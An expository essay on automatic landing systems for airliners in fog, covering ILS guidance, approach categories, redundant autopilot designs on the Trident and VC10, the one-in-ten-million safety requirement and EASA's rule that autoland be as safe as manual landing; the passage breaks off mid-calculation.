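# Autopilots and human pilots: the safety record of automatic landing in fog, and the standard a machine must meet to be preferred

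## How an airliner lands itself in fog, and how its safety is counted

An automatic landing system, or autoland, flies an airliner down the last few miles to the runway, lands it and often steers it along the runway after touchdown, while the pilots watch and stand ready to take over. Airlines have carried passengers this way since the 1960s. They wanted autoland because fog could close an airport like London Heathrow for days, and they still use it mostly when visibility along the runway is less than about 600 metres. From the start, engineers and regulators had to decide how safe such a system must be compared with a human pilot.

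An ordinary autopilot only holds a heading, an altitude or a programmed route, usually thousands of feet above the ground, so the pilots have time to respond if it disconnects. Autoland operates when the aircraft may be only fifty feet above the ground. It needs more accurate position information, control of thrust as well as flight path, and a design that copes with a failure in the last few seconds. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets the certification standards for such systems in Europe. Its *Easy Access Rules for All-Weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022) defines the system to include the sensors, computers, actuators and power supplies that bring the aircraft to touchdown, as well as the displays and controls through which a pilot supervises them.

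### One landing, in order

The aircraft follows an instrument landing system (ILS), a pair of radio beams from the runway. The localizer antenna, beyond the far end of the runway, marks the centre line. The glideslope antenna, beside the runway about 1,000 feet past the threshold (the near end), marks a descent path of about three degrees. Each antenna sends two overlapping signals with different tones. A receiver in the aircraft compares their strength, and the aircraft is on the path when the two are equal.

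Some miles from the runway, the crew steer the aircraft towards the localizer beam at a shallow angle. The autopilot captures the beam and turns the aircraft onto the centre line. It then captures the glideslope, usually from below, and begins the descent. An automatic throttle holds the approach speed. EASA normally requires automatic thrust control to touchdown, unless the manufacturer shows that pilots can manage the speed by hand without excessive workload and still land within limits.

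The beams measure error as an angle, so the same reading means a smaller error in feet closer to the runway. The aircraft also has less distance left to correct it. At 180 knots an aircraft covers about 3,000 feet in ten seconds. It therefore has time for a ten-second correction at a height of 300 feet, some 6,000 feet from touchdown, but not at 100 feet, when only 2,000 feet remain.

The autopilot should not follow the glideslope all the way to the runway, because at 140 knots the aircraft would touch down at about 12 feet per second. The touchdown limit in EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) is 10 feet per second, or the airframe's own certified limit if that is higher. Close to the ground, the autopilot therefore has to switch to a radio altimeter, which measures height from the echo of radio waves sent straight down. Early systems stopped following the glideslope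 at about 200 feet and held the descent of the previous few seconds until the radio altimeter showed the flare height. In the flare, at around 50 feet, the nose comes up and the descent slows.

A radio altimeter measures height above whatever lies directly below the aircraft, which for most of the approach is not the runway. An automatic landing therefore depends partly on the shape of the ground in front of the runway. According to the *Manual of All-Weather Operations* (2024), the standard guidance on flying in poor visibility from the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the critical strip extends 60 metres to each side of the extended centre line and at least 300 metres back from the threshold. Low ground under the approach can delay a height signal, high ground can trigger it early, and ridges and valleys can give the autopilot wrong heights.

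In a crosswind, an aircraft approaches with its nose pointed partly into the wind, and it must straighten before the wheels touch. *Automatic Landings in Daily Operation*, an article by Captain Norden that Airbus published in July 2011, describes an approach on which the aircraft still pointed 6.5 degrees left of its track at 30 feet. At that height the autopilot's align mode engaged to turn the nose onto the runway heading, and the mode that reduces thrust engaged too. After touchdown the autopilot still follows the localizer, steering along the centre line while the aircraft slows. Norden considers an automatic landing complete only when the aircraft has reached taxi speed.

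### Three categories, and three parties that must qualify

Authorities sort approaches by how low an aircraft may descend before the pilots must see something, and by how far they must be able to see. The decision height is the height at which the crew must abandon the approach and climb away (a go-around) unless they have the required view of the runway or its lights. Runway visual range (RVR) is the distance a pilot can see along the runway, which instruments beside it estimate. These are ICAO's current limits:

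| Category | Decision height | Visibility |
|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet or higher | RVR of at least 550 m, or visibility of at least 800 m |
| II | Below 200 feet, down to 100 feet | RVR of at least 300 m |
| III | Below 100 feet, or none | RVR below 300 m, or no limit |

At 200 feet on a three-degree path, the touchdown zone is about 1,100 metres ahead. A pilot with an RVR of 550 metres cannot see it yet and has to judge the aircraft's position from the approach lights. In Category III, the pilot may have nothing to judge it from. The practical minimum is an RVR of about 75 metres, because the crew still has to see well enough to taxi after landing. ICAO dropped the lettered subcategories of Category III in the 2024 edition, but many flight manuals still refer to IIIA (an RVR of at least 175 metres) and IIIB (down to 50 metres).

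Landing in fog requires a specially equipped airport and a trained crew as well as a capable aircraft. The airport needs a more reliable ILS than usual, with standby power, a fuller set of lights, RVR readings from three points along the runway, and a zone free of obstacles. The crew need training and recent practice, mostly in simulators, where instructors make parts of the system fail. ICAO asks instructors to keep these failures rare enough that crews do not lose confidence in the equipment. It also wants pilots warned against disconnecting the autopilot too early, when they glimpse a few lights but not enough to judge pitch or descent. The training therefore has to teach pilots to rely on the system about as much as its reliability justifies, because they can trust it too much or too little.

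The airport also has to protect the beams, because a large aircraft or vehicle near the antennas reflects the signals and bends the path the next arrival follows. In low visibility, controllers hold taxiing aircraft further back from the runway and time departures so that each one has flown past the localizer antenna before the next arrival descends to 200 feet. The extra spacing means fewer landings per hour.

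Airports usually drop these precautions in clear weather, which is when crews tend to practise automatic landings. Norden advises crews to treat even a Category III runway as a Category I runway whenever the protection is off. The risk appears in one of Norden's cases, in which a crew was practising at New York's JFK airport in good visibility. The crosswind was about 22 knots, against a limit of 23, and at 500 feet the aircraft was still 23 knots too fast. Another jet took off ahead of it as it passed between 200 and 100 feet. From 30 feet down, the landing aircraft drifted to the right of the localizer. It touched down, veered left and struck two runway edge lights, but the damage was limited to scraped paint. The pilots disconnected the autopilot three seconds after the first wheels touched.

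### What happens when a part fails

Suppose two computers each calculate the control movements and a monitor compares the results. If they disagree, the comparison does not show which is wrong, so the safe response is to disconnect both and leave the aircraft in trim and on its path. Such a system is fail-passive, which ICAO defines as one where a failure causes no significant deviation but the landing will not be completed automatically. A pilot must then land by hand or go around.

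With a third computer, the two that agree can outvote the one that differs and continue the landing. Two self-checking pairs of computers also allow this, because if one pair fails, the other takes over. Both designs are fail-operational, meaning that the system can still complete the approach, flare and landing after a failure. A hybrid system combines a fail-passive autopilot with a backup head-up display, a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight that shows guidance for finishing the landing by hand.

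How much the pilots must see depends on the system's design. For a fail-passive landing, ICAO calls for a decision height, generally 50 feet or lower in Category III, at which the pilot needs at least three consecutive runway or approach lights in view. With a fail-operational system that uses a decision height, the pilot needs to see one centre-line light. If there is no decision height, the pilots do not need to see anything before touchdown.

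Crews who land with no decision height generally use an alert height instead, typically 100 feet or less, which determines how they respond to equipment failures regardless of what they can see outside. If a required backup fails above the alert height, the crew go around. If it fails below, they let the automatic landing continue, because the remaining equipment can complete it and another failure in the few seconds left is very unlikely.

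### Counting accidents that almost never happen

Engineers write these chances as powers of ten: 10^-6 is one in a million, 10^-7 one in ten million, and 10^-9 one in a billion. Such a number means little unless the reader knows whether it is per landing or per flight hour. The one-in-ten-million figure for landing in fog, which goes back to British work that began in the 1950s, is per landing. EASA's limits on how often an aircraft may touch down too short, too long or too far to one side are also per landing. Rules for aircraft systems in general use chances per flight hour.

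The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how to calculate the probability of a failure per flight hour. Engineers predict how many times the failure will occur over the whole life of every aircraft of a type, and divide by the total hours those aircraft will fly. In practice they usually take the probability for one typical flight and divide by its length in hours. For a danger that exists only at landing, the hourly figure therefore falls as flights get longer, even if the landing is just as dangerous. A 10^-7 chance of an accident per landing becomes 5 × 10^-8 per hour on two-hour flights and 10^-8 per hour on ten-hour flights.

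Regulators also describe the likelihood of a failure in words. The FAA defines each term by how often a failure should occur in service, and Sofema Aviation (2024), a training firm, lists the corresponding numerical ranges. We can check whether the definitions match the ranges with a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in all.

| Class | Probability per flight hour | Expected in service | Events in the invented fleet |
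|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | Above 10^-5 | At least once in the life of each aircraft | More than 900 |
| Remote | 10^-5 to 10^-7 | Not to each aircraft, but several times across a number of them | 9 to 900 |
| Extremely remote | 10^-7 to 10^-9 | A few times in the life of the whole type | 0.09 to 9 |
| Extremely improbable | 10^-9 or less | Never in the life of the whole type | 0.09 or fewer |

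The worse the outcome of a failure, the rarer the failure has to be. One that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, must be extremely improbable. The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is, and treats calculated probabilities as a supplement to engineering judgement.

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the aim for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in ten million hours, or 10^-7 per hour. If about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, which gives the figure of 10^-9 per hour for a single failure.

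Such rates are too low to confirm by observation alone. After *n* landings without an accident, one can say with 95% confidence only that the true accident rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 10^-7 per landing would therefore take some 30 million landings without an accident. Norden reports that one airline recorded 725 automatic landings over three years and judged five of them unsuccessful, none with significant consequences. That is a good record, but on its own it rules out only an accident rate above roughly 1 in 240. The remaining evidence has to come from simulation and analysis of how the parts fail.

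### Why machine and pilot are hard to compare

Comparing the accident rates of autopilots and pilots would mislead, even with millions of landings on each side, because they land in different weather. Crews use autoland in fog, which tends to come with light winds, but land by hand on gusty days because automatic systems have wind limits. For a Boeing 747-400, these are 25 knots of headwind or crosswind and 10 knots of tailwind. Crews also choose autoland for reasons that affect risk. Norden recommends it for tired crews after a night flight, for landings into a low sun, and for a pilot whose colleague has fallen ill. A fair comparison would have to match landings for wind, visibility and the state of the crew.

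There is also no airline record of autoland by itself, because pilots supervise every landing, so accident statistics measure the autopilot and pilots together. On an approach to Singapore that Norden describes, the localizer signal became unreliable at 300 feet for about ten seconds. A red warning came on at about 200 feet, and the pilots, who could see the runway, disconnected the autopilot and landed by hand. In Taipei, another crew took over when a disturbed localizer signal pulled the aircraft left and then right during the roll-out. Neither case appears in accident statistics. Counting both as accidents that the pilots prevented would overstate the evidence, since the Singapore signal recovered and nobody knows how that landing would have ended.

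In dense fog, there may be no manual landing to compare with an automatic one. A pilot without special guidance is not allowed to attempt a landing at an RVR of 75 metres. Under what ICAO calls an approach ban, a crew cannot even descend below 1,000 feet above the airport if the reported visibility is under their minimum. Without autoland, the flight would usually divert to an airport with better weather. Diverting has risks, such as a longer flight on less fuel and an approach the crew had not planned to fly, but they are not the risks of landing blind. Compared with diverting, much of the benefit of autoland is punctuality. EASA's certification standard instead requires automatic landing to be at least as safe as manual landing, and pilots make nearly all manual landings when they can see the runway.

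## The Trident airliner and the one-in-ten-million requirement

British engineers had to put a number on "as safe as a pilot" before any regulation required one, largely for British European Airways (BEA). BEA flew Britain's short routes from Heathrow, where fog and coal smoke hung over the runways in still winter air. After the Second World War, it had several accidents on approaches in poor visibility. BEA concluded that pilots can very easily misread a few lights glimpsed through fog, especially while also flying on instruments. It therefore had one pilot fly the approach on instruments while the other looked out for the lights and took over for the landing. After further accidents, crews could start an approach only if the reported visibility met a minimum.

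This made approaches safer but did not reopen a closed airport. The Spectator's *Fog Landings for Airliners* quotes the engineer F. W. Meredith, who told the Royal Aeronautical Society in 1930 that air transport in fog was already practicable but involved "an element of risk". For the Trident, a jet that BEA ordered with fog in mind, engineers and regulators had to specify how much risk was acceptable.

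### From a wide miss to a repeatable landing

The British government set up the Blind Landing Experimental Unit in 1945 and 1946 to serve both military and civil aviation. *Automatic Blind Landing* (Taylor, 1945) explained why the unit's engineers did not try to give pilots a picture of the runway. The radio waves would have to be short enough to show detail and long enough to get through any weather, and perhaps no wavelength was both. Taylor also argued that a pilot landing blind was only combining gyroscope readings with radio signals and moving the controls accordingly, which a machine could do too. But the paper left open whether a machine working by fixed laws could match a pilot, who weighs the signals differently depending on the situation.

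The first results were good enough for an approach but not for a landing. Taylor reported 100 automatic approaches with a probable error of 16 yards, so about half came within 16 yards of the runway's centre line. On a runway 50 yards wide, errors of that size at touchdown would put nearly three in ten aircraft off the side. A better autopilot could not have fixed this by itself, because the radio beam alone had a probable error of 11 yards.

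The unit's answer was to lay magnetic "leader" cables about a mile long on either side of the runway, which a detector in the aircraft could follow very accurately. For height, it developed a radio altimeter that could distinguish differences of two feet. Taylor's rule for the flare was to keep the rate of descent proportional to height:

dH/dt = −H/k

Here H is height and k is a time in seconds. Pilots landing by eye followed the same sort of curve, with k at about 1.5 seconds, but the altimeter worked best with k at about 4.5 seconds. With that value, an aircraft descending at 10 feet per second would begin its flare at 45 feet and would have slowed its descent to 2 feet per second by 9 feet. An aircraft that followed the curve exactly would never reach the ground, so a practical system has to aim slightly below the runway.

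Accounts differ over which aircraft first demonstrated the whole system, on 3 July 1950. Some name the Vickers Varsity, but Roy Easson (2011), in *The development of Automatic Landing*, names the much smaller de Havilland Devon. Easson, who worked at the unit from 1955 to 1958, dates the Varsity's first fully automatic landing to 11 November 1954, after engineers had fitted it with flare and coupling equipment from the Devon. That sequence makes sense only if the 1950 aircraft was the Devon. A Boeing 247 had landed itself before either of them, in early 1945, by following a radio beam straight onto the ground without a flare.

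Easson did much of the experimental flying on a Canberra jet, which at first tended to land on its nose wheel. By August 1958 the logbook entry read "hands and feet off". The Blind Landing Experimental Unit's *B.L.E.U. Demonstration* (1958), a brief for newsreel companies, reported a total of over 2,000 fully automatic landings by that October. In December 1962 the aviation minister, Julian Amery, told Parliament there had been more than 10,000 safe landings, according to Hansard (1962), the official record of debates.

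Cables suited test airfields and bomber bases, but many civil airports had no room for them, so the engineers went back to the instrument landing system and improved its aerials. By 1958 they had made landings using only the localizer for left-right guidance, and new transmitters in the early 1960s made the cables obsolete.

Charnley (1959), the unit's superintendent, reported in *Blind Landing* that the automatic system performed much better in all weathers than pilots did by hand in good visibility. But the comparison measured precision in ordinary landings, which does not show how often a rare failure will cause a crash. A system can touch down within the same few yards thousands of times and still crash if a component fails at 30 feet. Charnley's system had only one channel, so nothing could take over from a failed part, and Charnley called safety and reliability the outstanding problem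 for civil use. Even if none of the 10,000 landings had ended in an accident, they would rule out only an accident rate worse than about 1 in 3,300.

### The American objection

American officials had for years preferred to have the pilot fly by hand with better guidance. A good argument for this is that a pilot who is already flying the aircraft does not have to take over when the equipment fails. The British replied that a pilot in thick fog follows the same instruments as the autopilot, but less accurately.

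In 1961 the FAA sent a Douglas DC-7 to the unit's airfield at Bedford, where engineers installed the British system and tested it. More tests followed at Atlantic City. According to Easson, a former member of the British unit, these tests convinced the Americans, who from then on strongly supported full automation. The system still had only one channel, so the tests could show that it landed the aircraft well but not that it would survive a fault.

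The pilots who would have to monitor the system also needed persuading. Majendie (1963), in *Automatic Landing*, argued that there was no real conflict between man and machine. The automatic system would not change the number of crew or a pilot's basic responsibilities, and it could make flying safer if airlines understood what it implied. Majendie worked for Smiths, which was building the Trident's autopilot, so he had an interest in reassuring pilots. Autoland has not changed the number of crew since then, as he argued.

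The claim about responsibilities is harder to accept as it stands. The pilot stayed responsible for the landing, but the work changed. In the Blind Landing Experimental Unit's description for the newsreels, the pilot selected "automatic landing" and then only monitored the instruments until touchdown. If those instruments use the same radio beam as the autopilot, a bent beam can cause errors in both. Charnley had already mentioned that the pilot might need an independent pictorial display to check against.

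### Where one in ten million came from

The Air Registration Board, which certified British aircraft, specified a level of safety for automatic landing systems and left the designer to show, by analysis and test, that a system reached it. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, authorities found detailed design rules too constraining for equipment with so many connections and dependencies.

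The Board required the risk of a fatal accident during automatic landing to be less than one in ten million landings. *Aircraft system safety*, a thesis from City University London, gives the most explicit account of the requirement's origin. In the late 1950s, manufacturers asked the Board how reliable their systems had to be. The Board's statistics showed about one accident per million flying hours from all causes, and about one per ten million hours from failures of aircraft systems. The Board made the lower rate the maximum for new systems.

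The one-in-ten-million requirement only loosely supports the common description of the system as ten times safer than a pilot. The requirement is ten times stricter than the accident rate from all causes, which includes pilots' mistakes, but that rate covers whole flights and not just landings by hand. It is the same as the rate for equipment failures, so by that comparison the new system only had to be no worse than the old ones. The Board chose a reasonable limit, but the statistics did not dictate that particular figure.

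The units also changed, from flying hours to landings. This made little difference for BEA's short flights. One of its Tridents flew 23,210 hours and made 19,482 landings, or about 1.2 hours per landing, according to the FAST Museum's *Hawker Siddeley Trident 3 G-AWZI*.

It is not clear that any one person chose the figure. In March 1960, R. W. Howard and G. S. Bishop gave a paper on the reliability of automatic landing equipment to a committee of the Board. Howard (1992) lists that paper among the references in *Breaking through the 106 barrier*. The Board's *Airworthiness Requirements for Auto-flare and Automatic Landing* followed in November 1961. Tait (1994), in *Reliability, safety and civil aviation*, cites it as Paper 367, and others call it BCAR 367, after the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements. Walter Tye, a senior engineer at the Board, is the person most closely associated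 with the method, and in 1962 he presented a paper on how reliable future aircraft would need to be.

The requirement later became influential, but it started informally. Mayes pointed out in *Autolanding and Safety* (1968) that it still did not appear in the published British requirements. The rules for blind landing were still technical notes and working drafts, because the Board did not want to invent arbitrary regulations for something so new.

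A designer still had to divide the permitted risk of one in ten million between landings where everything worked but the aircraft touched down in the wrong place and landings where something failed. The Concorde team later divided up the risk for a whole aircraft. The familiar limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure rests on their round-number guess that there were 100 possible failures of that kind.

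In *Systematic Safety* (1982), Tye and E. Lloyd tested the result against common sense. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have one such accident in 30-odd years, which they considered close to "virtually never". Ladkin (2024) quotes this passage in *Difference between software reliability and astrology* and notes that fleets are now far larger. With 10,000 aircraft, the same rate would mean about three accidents a year.

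### Three channels and a vote

The Trident's designers met the requirement with three complete autopilot channels that shared no parts. Each channel calculated its own control movements and produced its own physical output. Torque switches compared the three outputs. If one channel pulled against the other two, the switches disconnected it and the remaining two finished the landing. Brown and Gurney's *Manual landings in Category 3 conditions* uses the Trident as its example of the fail-operational approach, which most authorities then thought essential when the runway visual range was below 400 metres.

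The benefit is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a channel fails once in 1,000 hours on average, that all three are working when the last minute of the landing begins, and that losing the autopilot in that minute is always fatal. The chance *p* that a given channel fails within the minute is 1 in 60,000. There are three ways to pick two channels out of three, so the chance of losing two is about:

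3*p*² = 3 × (1/60,000)² ≈ 8 × 10^-10

| Design | Chance of losing the autopilot in the last minute |
|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 60,000 |
| Three channels that fail independently | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| Three channels, where 1 first failure in 100 also disables a second channel | 1 in 2 million |
| The Board's limit for all causes | 1 in 10 million |

To meet the limit with one channel, engineers would need equipment that failed once in about 167,000 hours. With three channels, each could fail about once every 100 hours and the system would still be just under the limit. On paper, triplication made the requirement easy to meet with 1960s electronics, which could not have met it with a single channel.

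This result depends on the channels failing independently, because otherwise their failure probabilities can't simply be multiplied. The third row of the table shows that even a small chance of a shared failure spoils the result. A shared power supply, a wiring fault common to all three channels or a design error could cause such a failure. Giving each channel separate parts protects against the first two but not against a design error, which every channel would have. Voting also can't detect a bad radio beam, because three healthy channels will all follow it.

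The voting also disconnected the autopilot when nothing was wrong, because small differences between healthy channels tripped the switches. Engineers eventually stopped these "nuisance disconnects" by building a controlled amount of slack into the switches. The more disagreement a switch tolerates, however, the larger a real error has to be before the switch acts.

### The VC10's two autopilots

The British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), BEA's long-haul counterpart, chose a different system for its Vickers VC10. Lumsden's *Autoland Development for the VC10* describes two self-checking autopilots, one flying the landing while the other followed along. Each had its own comparison channel, power supplies and connections to the controls.

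On the same invented numbers, the chance of losing both of the VC10's autopilots is *p*², a third of the Trident's figure, because there is only one pair to lose. But a monitored autopilot contains roughly twice as much equipment as a plain channel. If that doubles its failure rate, the chance becomes 4*p*², slightly worse than the Trident's. The manufacturers had also expected the VC10's arrangement to be lighter and cheaper, but Lumsden found little difference in weight or cost either.

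The main weakness was the changeover between autopilots. When the first disconnected, the second was often slightly out of sync with it, so the aircraft lurched as control passed across, and the lurch made the second disconnect too. The mechanism meant to protect against the first failure had caused the second, and multiplying the two failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent.

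The system performed very well when it worked. BOAC measured its errors in inches at a height of 150 feet, and the system could handle winds of up to 25 knots, which included more than 98% of the winds at Heathrow. Other problems appeared only when more aircraft were tested. The third one floated too far down the runway before touching down, and engineers had to reprogram the flare computer to allow for differences between individual airframes.

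The VC10 gained approval for Category II in 1969, but its nuisance disconnects never became rare enough for Category III. Each attempted fix took too long to evaluate. BOAC also had less reason to persist, because many of its routes went to Africa and Asia, where fog was seldom a problem. In 1973 British Airways, the successor to BOAC and BEA, decided to remove the automatic landing system from the VC10. Concorde used the same design with better electronics, and had made nearly 1,500 automatic landings in passenger service by 1980.

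### The Trident in service

The Trident's first automatic landing with passengers was only partly automatic. On 10 June 1965, a BEA flight from Paris landed at Heathrow with 80 passengers. *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965), a column in an aviation engineering journal, called it an "Autoflare" landing and noted that the Board had approved the equipment only a week earlier. The autopilot controlled pitch down to touchdown, while a pilot who could see the runway steered by hand. The system had two channels rather than three, which was enough because the pilot could finish the landing if they disagreed. As the localizers improved, crews left the steering to the autopilot for longer, until it was making the entire landing.

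The first landing in real fog is often dated to 4 November 1964, at Heathrow, in visibility of 40 metres. The year must be wrong if passengers were on board, because the Board did not approve even autoflare for passenger flights until June 1965. *Trident Autoland*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, dates the landing to 4 November 1966 and identifies the aircraft as the Trident G-ARPB. The FAST Museum also gives 1966, but calls it a landing in scheduled passenger service. It was more likely a demonstration, because carrying passengers in 40-metre visibility would have gone far beyond what the Trident was cleared to do. The aircraft had no approval for Category II landings until February 1968 or for Category III until May 1972.

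A French Caravelle of the airline Air Inter has the better claim to the first Category III landing on a commercial flight. It flew from Lyon to Paris on 9 January 1969, two months after French authorities gave their approval.

In the years between, BEA's crews practised in clear weather. O. B. St John, the unit's superintendent in 1969, said in an address reported in *The necessity for all weather operations* that airlines had to demonstrate safety to the Board before using the systems in fog, and that one in ten million was "a higher level than yet attained". He was already considering whether a system that reliable would let airlines carry less fuel for diverting to another airport. On Concorde, this fuel would make up more than 10% of the loaded aircraft's weight, against about 6% for the payload, so even a small cut was attractive. But it would also leave the crew with less fuel to divert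 if automatic landing was not available.

By 1980 the Trident had made more than 50,000 automatic landings in service, compared with 3,500 for the VC10. Even if none of the 50,000 had ended in an accident, they would rule out only an accident rate worse than about 1 in 17,000. Showing a rate of one in ten million in the same way would take thirty million landings without an accident, which would have taken the fleet centuries at that pace. The case for one in ten million therefore still rested on the engineers' calculations, and on the three channels not failing for the same reason.

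## The European rule: automatic landing must be as safe as landing by hand

The modern European standard starts from a comparison with the pilot, rather than from a number as the Air Registration Board did. EASA's *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for All-weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022) requires automatic landing to be at least as safe as manual landing. This requirement was already in the first issue of the standard, which EASA's *Decision No. 2003/6/RM of the Executive Director of the Agency* (2003) brought into force. Issue 2, applicable from 31 March 2022, reworded it slightly without changing its substance.

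The rule adds a second comparison for fog. An approach with a decision height below 100 feet, or with none, must be at least as safe as the average Category I approach, a precision approach with a decision height of 200 feet or more.

Neither requirement includes an accident rate for pilots. A manufacturer has to keep its system within set limits on where the aircraft touches down and how often the equipment fails. EASA treats a system that meets these limits as safe enough, so the manufacturer does not have to find out how often pilots crash and then beat that figure. The limits therefore ensure that automatic landing is as safe as landing by hand only if they reflect how safely pilots land. The touchdown distances are the same in the 2022 text as in the 2003 text, so if pilots became safer at landing in those years, the distances were not tightened to match the stricter principle.

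### Why rare use does not excuse a high risk

A manufacturer might argue that a fairly dangerous system is acceptable because crews seldom use it. Suppose an automatic landing system has one accident in 100,000 landings, or 10^-5, and crews use it for 1% of their landings. Averaged over every landing the fleet makes, it adds:

0.01 × 10^-5 = 10^-7

Passengers who land in fog face a risk of 10^-5, a hundred times the Board's one in ten million, even if the average over all landings appears to meet that figure. In the same paragraph as the comparison with manual landing, EASA forbids manufacturers to average the risk this way by multiplying the probabilities by the proportion of landings that are automatic. The guidance for Category III also rules out multiplying by the proportion of approaches with a decision height below 100 feet.

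One reason for the ban is that the proportion depends on the airline and the weather, not the equipment. BOAC flew many routes where fog was rare, so averaging would have allowed it a worse autopilot than BEA. The proportion can also change after certification. If crews began using the same system for half their landings, its contribution would rise from 10^-7 to 5 × 10^-6 even though the aircraft had not changed.

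Someone who cares only about the total number of accidents could object that an average risk of 10^-7 per landing leads to the same number of deaths however it is spread. The ban gives more weight to the people on the foggy landing, who would otherwise carry a hundred times the average risk without knowing it.

This protection could rule out automatic landing even when it is safer than the alternative. For example, if manual landing in clear weather had one accident in ten million, automatic landing in fog had two, and diverting to another airport had three, automatic landing would fail the European test despite being safer than diverting. Whether this happens in practice depends on how dangerous diversions are, which the test leaves out.

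### Where the wheels may touch down

EASA gives an acceptable probability per landing for each of five kinds of bad touchdown. A manufacturer can use different values if a particular aircraft's characteristics justify them.

| Touchdown | On average | With one variable at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Too short: less than 60 m past the threshold | 10^-6 | 10^-5 |
| Too long: more than 823 m past the threshold | 10^-6 | 10^-5, with the limit moved to 914 m |
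| Too far sideways: outer landing gear more than 21 m from the centre line of a 45 m runway | 10^-6 | 10^-5 |
| Too hard: load above the structural limit | 10^-6 | 10^-5 |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 10^-7 | 10^-6 |

For the average column, engineers let every factor vary as it would in service, including wind, weight, balance, the quality of the radio beams and small differences between components. For the other column, they hold one factor at the worst value the approval allows and let the rest vary. If that factor is wind, the acceptable figure depends on how often airports report winds that strong.

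A condition that raised the risk of landing short to 10^-5 and occurred on one landing in ten would use up the entire average allowance by itself. The limits in the average column therefore restrict how often risky conditions can occur, while those in the worst-case column cap the risk in any condition, however rare it is.

EASA forbids averaging risk between automatic and manual landings, but allows some averaging between easy and difficult runways. When a manufacturer assesses a particular runway, whose slope and altitude are known, EASA accepts the worst-case figures as the test. These allow up to ten times the average risk, so a passenger who regularly flies to an airport with a difficult runway may face that much risk on every automatic landing there.

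Adding up the average column gives about 4 × 10^-6, or one bad touchdown in roughly 240,000 landings. This is about 40 times the Board's limit for fatal accidents, but most of these touchdowns would not be accidents. Landing gear 21 metres from the centre line still has a metre and a half of runway beside it, and an aircraft that touches down 850 metres along a long runway will normally stop. To stay within the limit of one fatal accident in ten million landings, no more than about one bad touchdown in 40 could be fatal, and that leaves no allowance for equipment failures. I find that proportion plausible, but only as engineering judgement, since nobody has measured it.

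American criteria use the same average figures. FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* is an advisory circular, so manufacturers may show safety in other ways, including through equivalent European criteria where the two agencies agree. The FAA applies a second, looser set of limits to landing systems that navigate by satellite with corrections from a ground station. Engineers must assume that a satellite or a ground receiver is already faulty and show that the chance of a bad touchdown is still no more than 10^-5, or 10^-6 for a wing strike. They may not lower the result to account for how rare such faults are. The European ban on averaging follows the same reasoning, that a danger must be acceptable when it arises, however rare it is.

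### How often the equipment may fail

The permitted rate of failure depends on how dangerous the consequences are. The landing system may cause a go-around below 500 feet on up to 5% of approaches, because a go-around is normally safe. Losing a fail-passive autopilot below the decision height is more serious, because the pilot must then land or climb away by hand with very little in view. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) and the paragraphs that follow it allow this at most once in 1,000 approaches.

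One failure in 1,000 descents is a lenient standard for hardware. The descent from 100 feet to touchdown takes roughly ten seconds, so the limit allows one failure every 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours of operation. Electronics that broke down that often would be useless in an airliner. The limit makes more sense as a control on nuisance disconnects, the problem that kept the VC10 out of Category III. EASA suggests that manufacturers may need to measure the monitored signals in flight to find out how often each one reaches the warning threshold.

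The lenient figure also requires the pilot to be very reliable. If the autopilot fails once in 1,000 approaches and the overall target is one accident in ten million, the pilot can mishandle no more than one takeover in 10,000. Manufacturers have to show that a pilot can land safely after such a failure, and that a go-around does not need "exceptional piloting skill, alertness or strength". They typically fly about ten go-arounds and support these with simulator tests. A pilot who failed one time in ten would still have a 35% chance of completing ten in a row. These tests establish that the aircraft can climb away safely from a low height, but they provide little evidence of how reliably a surprised crew will do it.

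For a fail-operational system, the chance of losing the whole system below the alert height must be "extremely remote". The paragraph gives no number, but in the general rules for aircraft systems the term means a probability between 10^-7 and 10^-9 per flight hour. The FAA uses the same term for the descent from 200 feet, and requires a total loss without warning to be "extremely improbable", the strictest class. After a first failure, the system must keep working as a fail-passive system. EASA also asks for special precautions against redundant parts disconnecting together, as happened on the VC10, where the second autopilot used to disconnect when the first did.

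For landings with no decision height, EASA expects the ground equipment that transmits the radio beams to have at most a 0.5 × 10^-9 chance of sending false guidance and at most a 2 × 10^-6 chance of cutting out. The limit for false guidance is 4,000 times smaller. An autopilot can detect a missing signal, but voting between its channels does not expose a false one.

### A hundred landings and a simulator

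Most of the evidence that a system meets these limits comes from simulation. Engineers model the aircraft and its autopilot, then simulate landings with different winds, loads, beam errors and component tolerances. They also fly real landings, typically about 100, to check the simulation's predictions.

EASA wants these flights to include difficult conditions, including the strongest steady wind for which the manufacturer seeks approval. If the wind does not get that strong during testing, four landings in at least 80% of that wind speed may be enough, provided that the simulation matches them and the autopilot still has control to spare. Pilots also fly some landings 5 knots too slow and others 10 knots too fast. The analysis has to cover uneven ground, such as a 20-foot sea wall 60 metres before the threshold, where the radio altimeter's reading suddenly drops by 20 feet.

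A small error in the measured spread of touchdown points can cause a large error in the estimated chance of landing short. Suppose touchdown points follow a bell curve centred midway between the limits for too short and too long, about 440 metres past the threshold. To keep the chance of landing short at 10^-6, the standard deviation can be no more than 80 metres. But 100 landings can estimate the standard deviation only to within about 14% either way. If it were really 91 metres, the test landings would look almost the same, but the chance of landing short would be about 1.5 × 10^-5, which is 15 times the limit.

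A simulator can run millions of landings and count the bad ones, so engineers don't have to assume that the results follow a bell curve. But its rare results still depend on the rare winds and errors that engineers put into the model, and 100 real landings mostly check the common ones. Simulation is good at finding an autopilot that lands badly in a known kind of crosswind, but it can't find a hazard that nobody thought to model.

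### Why testing cannot reach one in ten million

Accident-free landings in service are a more direct kind of evidence, but the 3/*n* rule limits how much they can show. The rule comes from a short calculation. If each landing has a probability *p* of an accident, the chance of *n* landings without one is:

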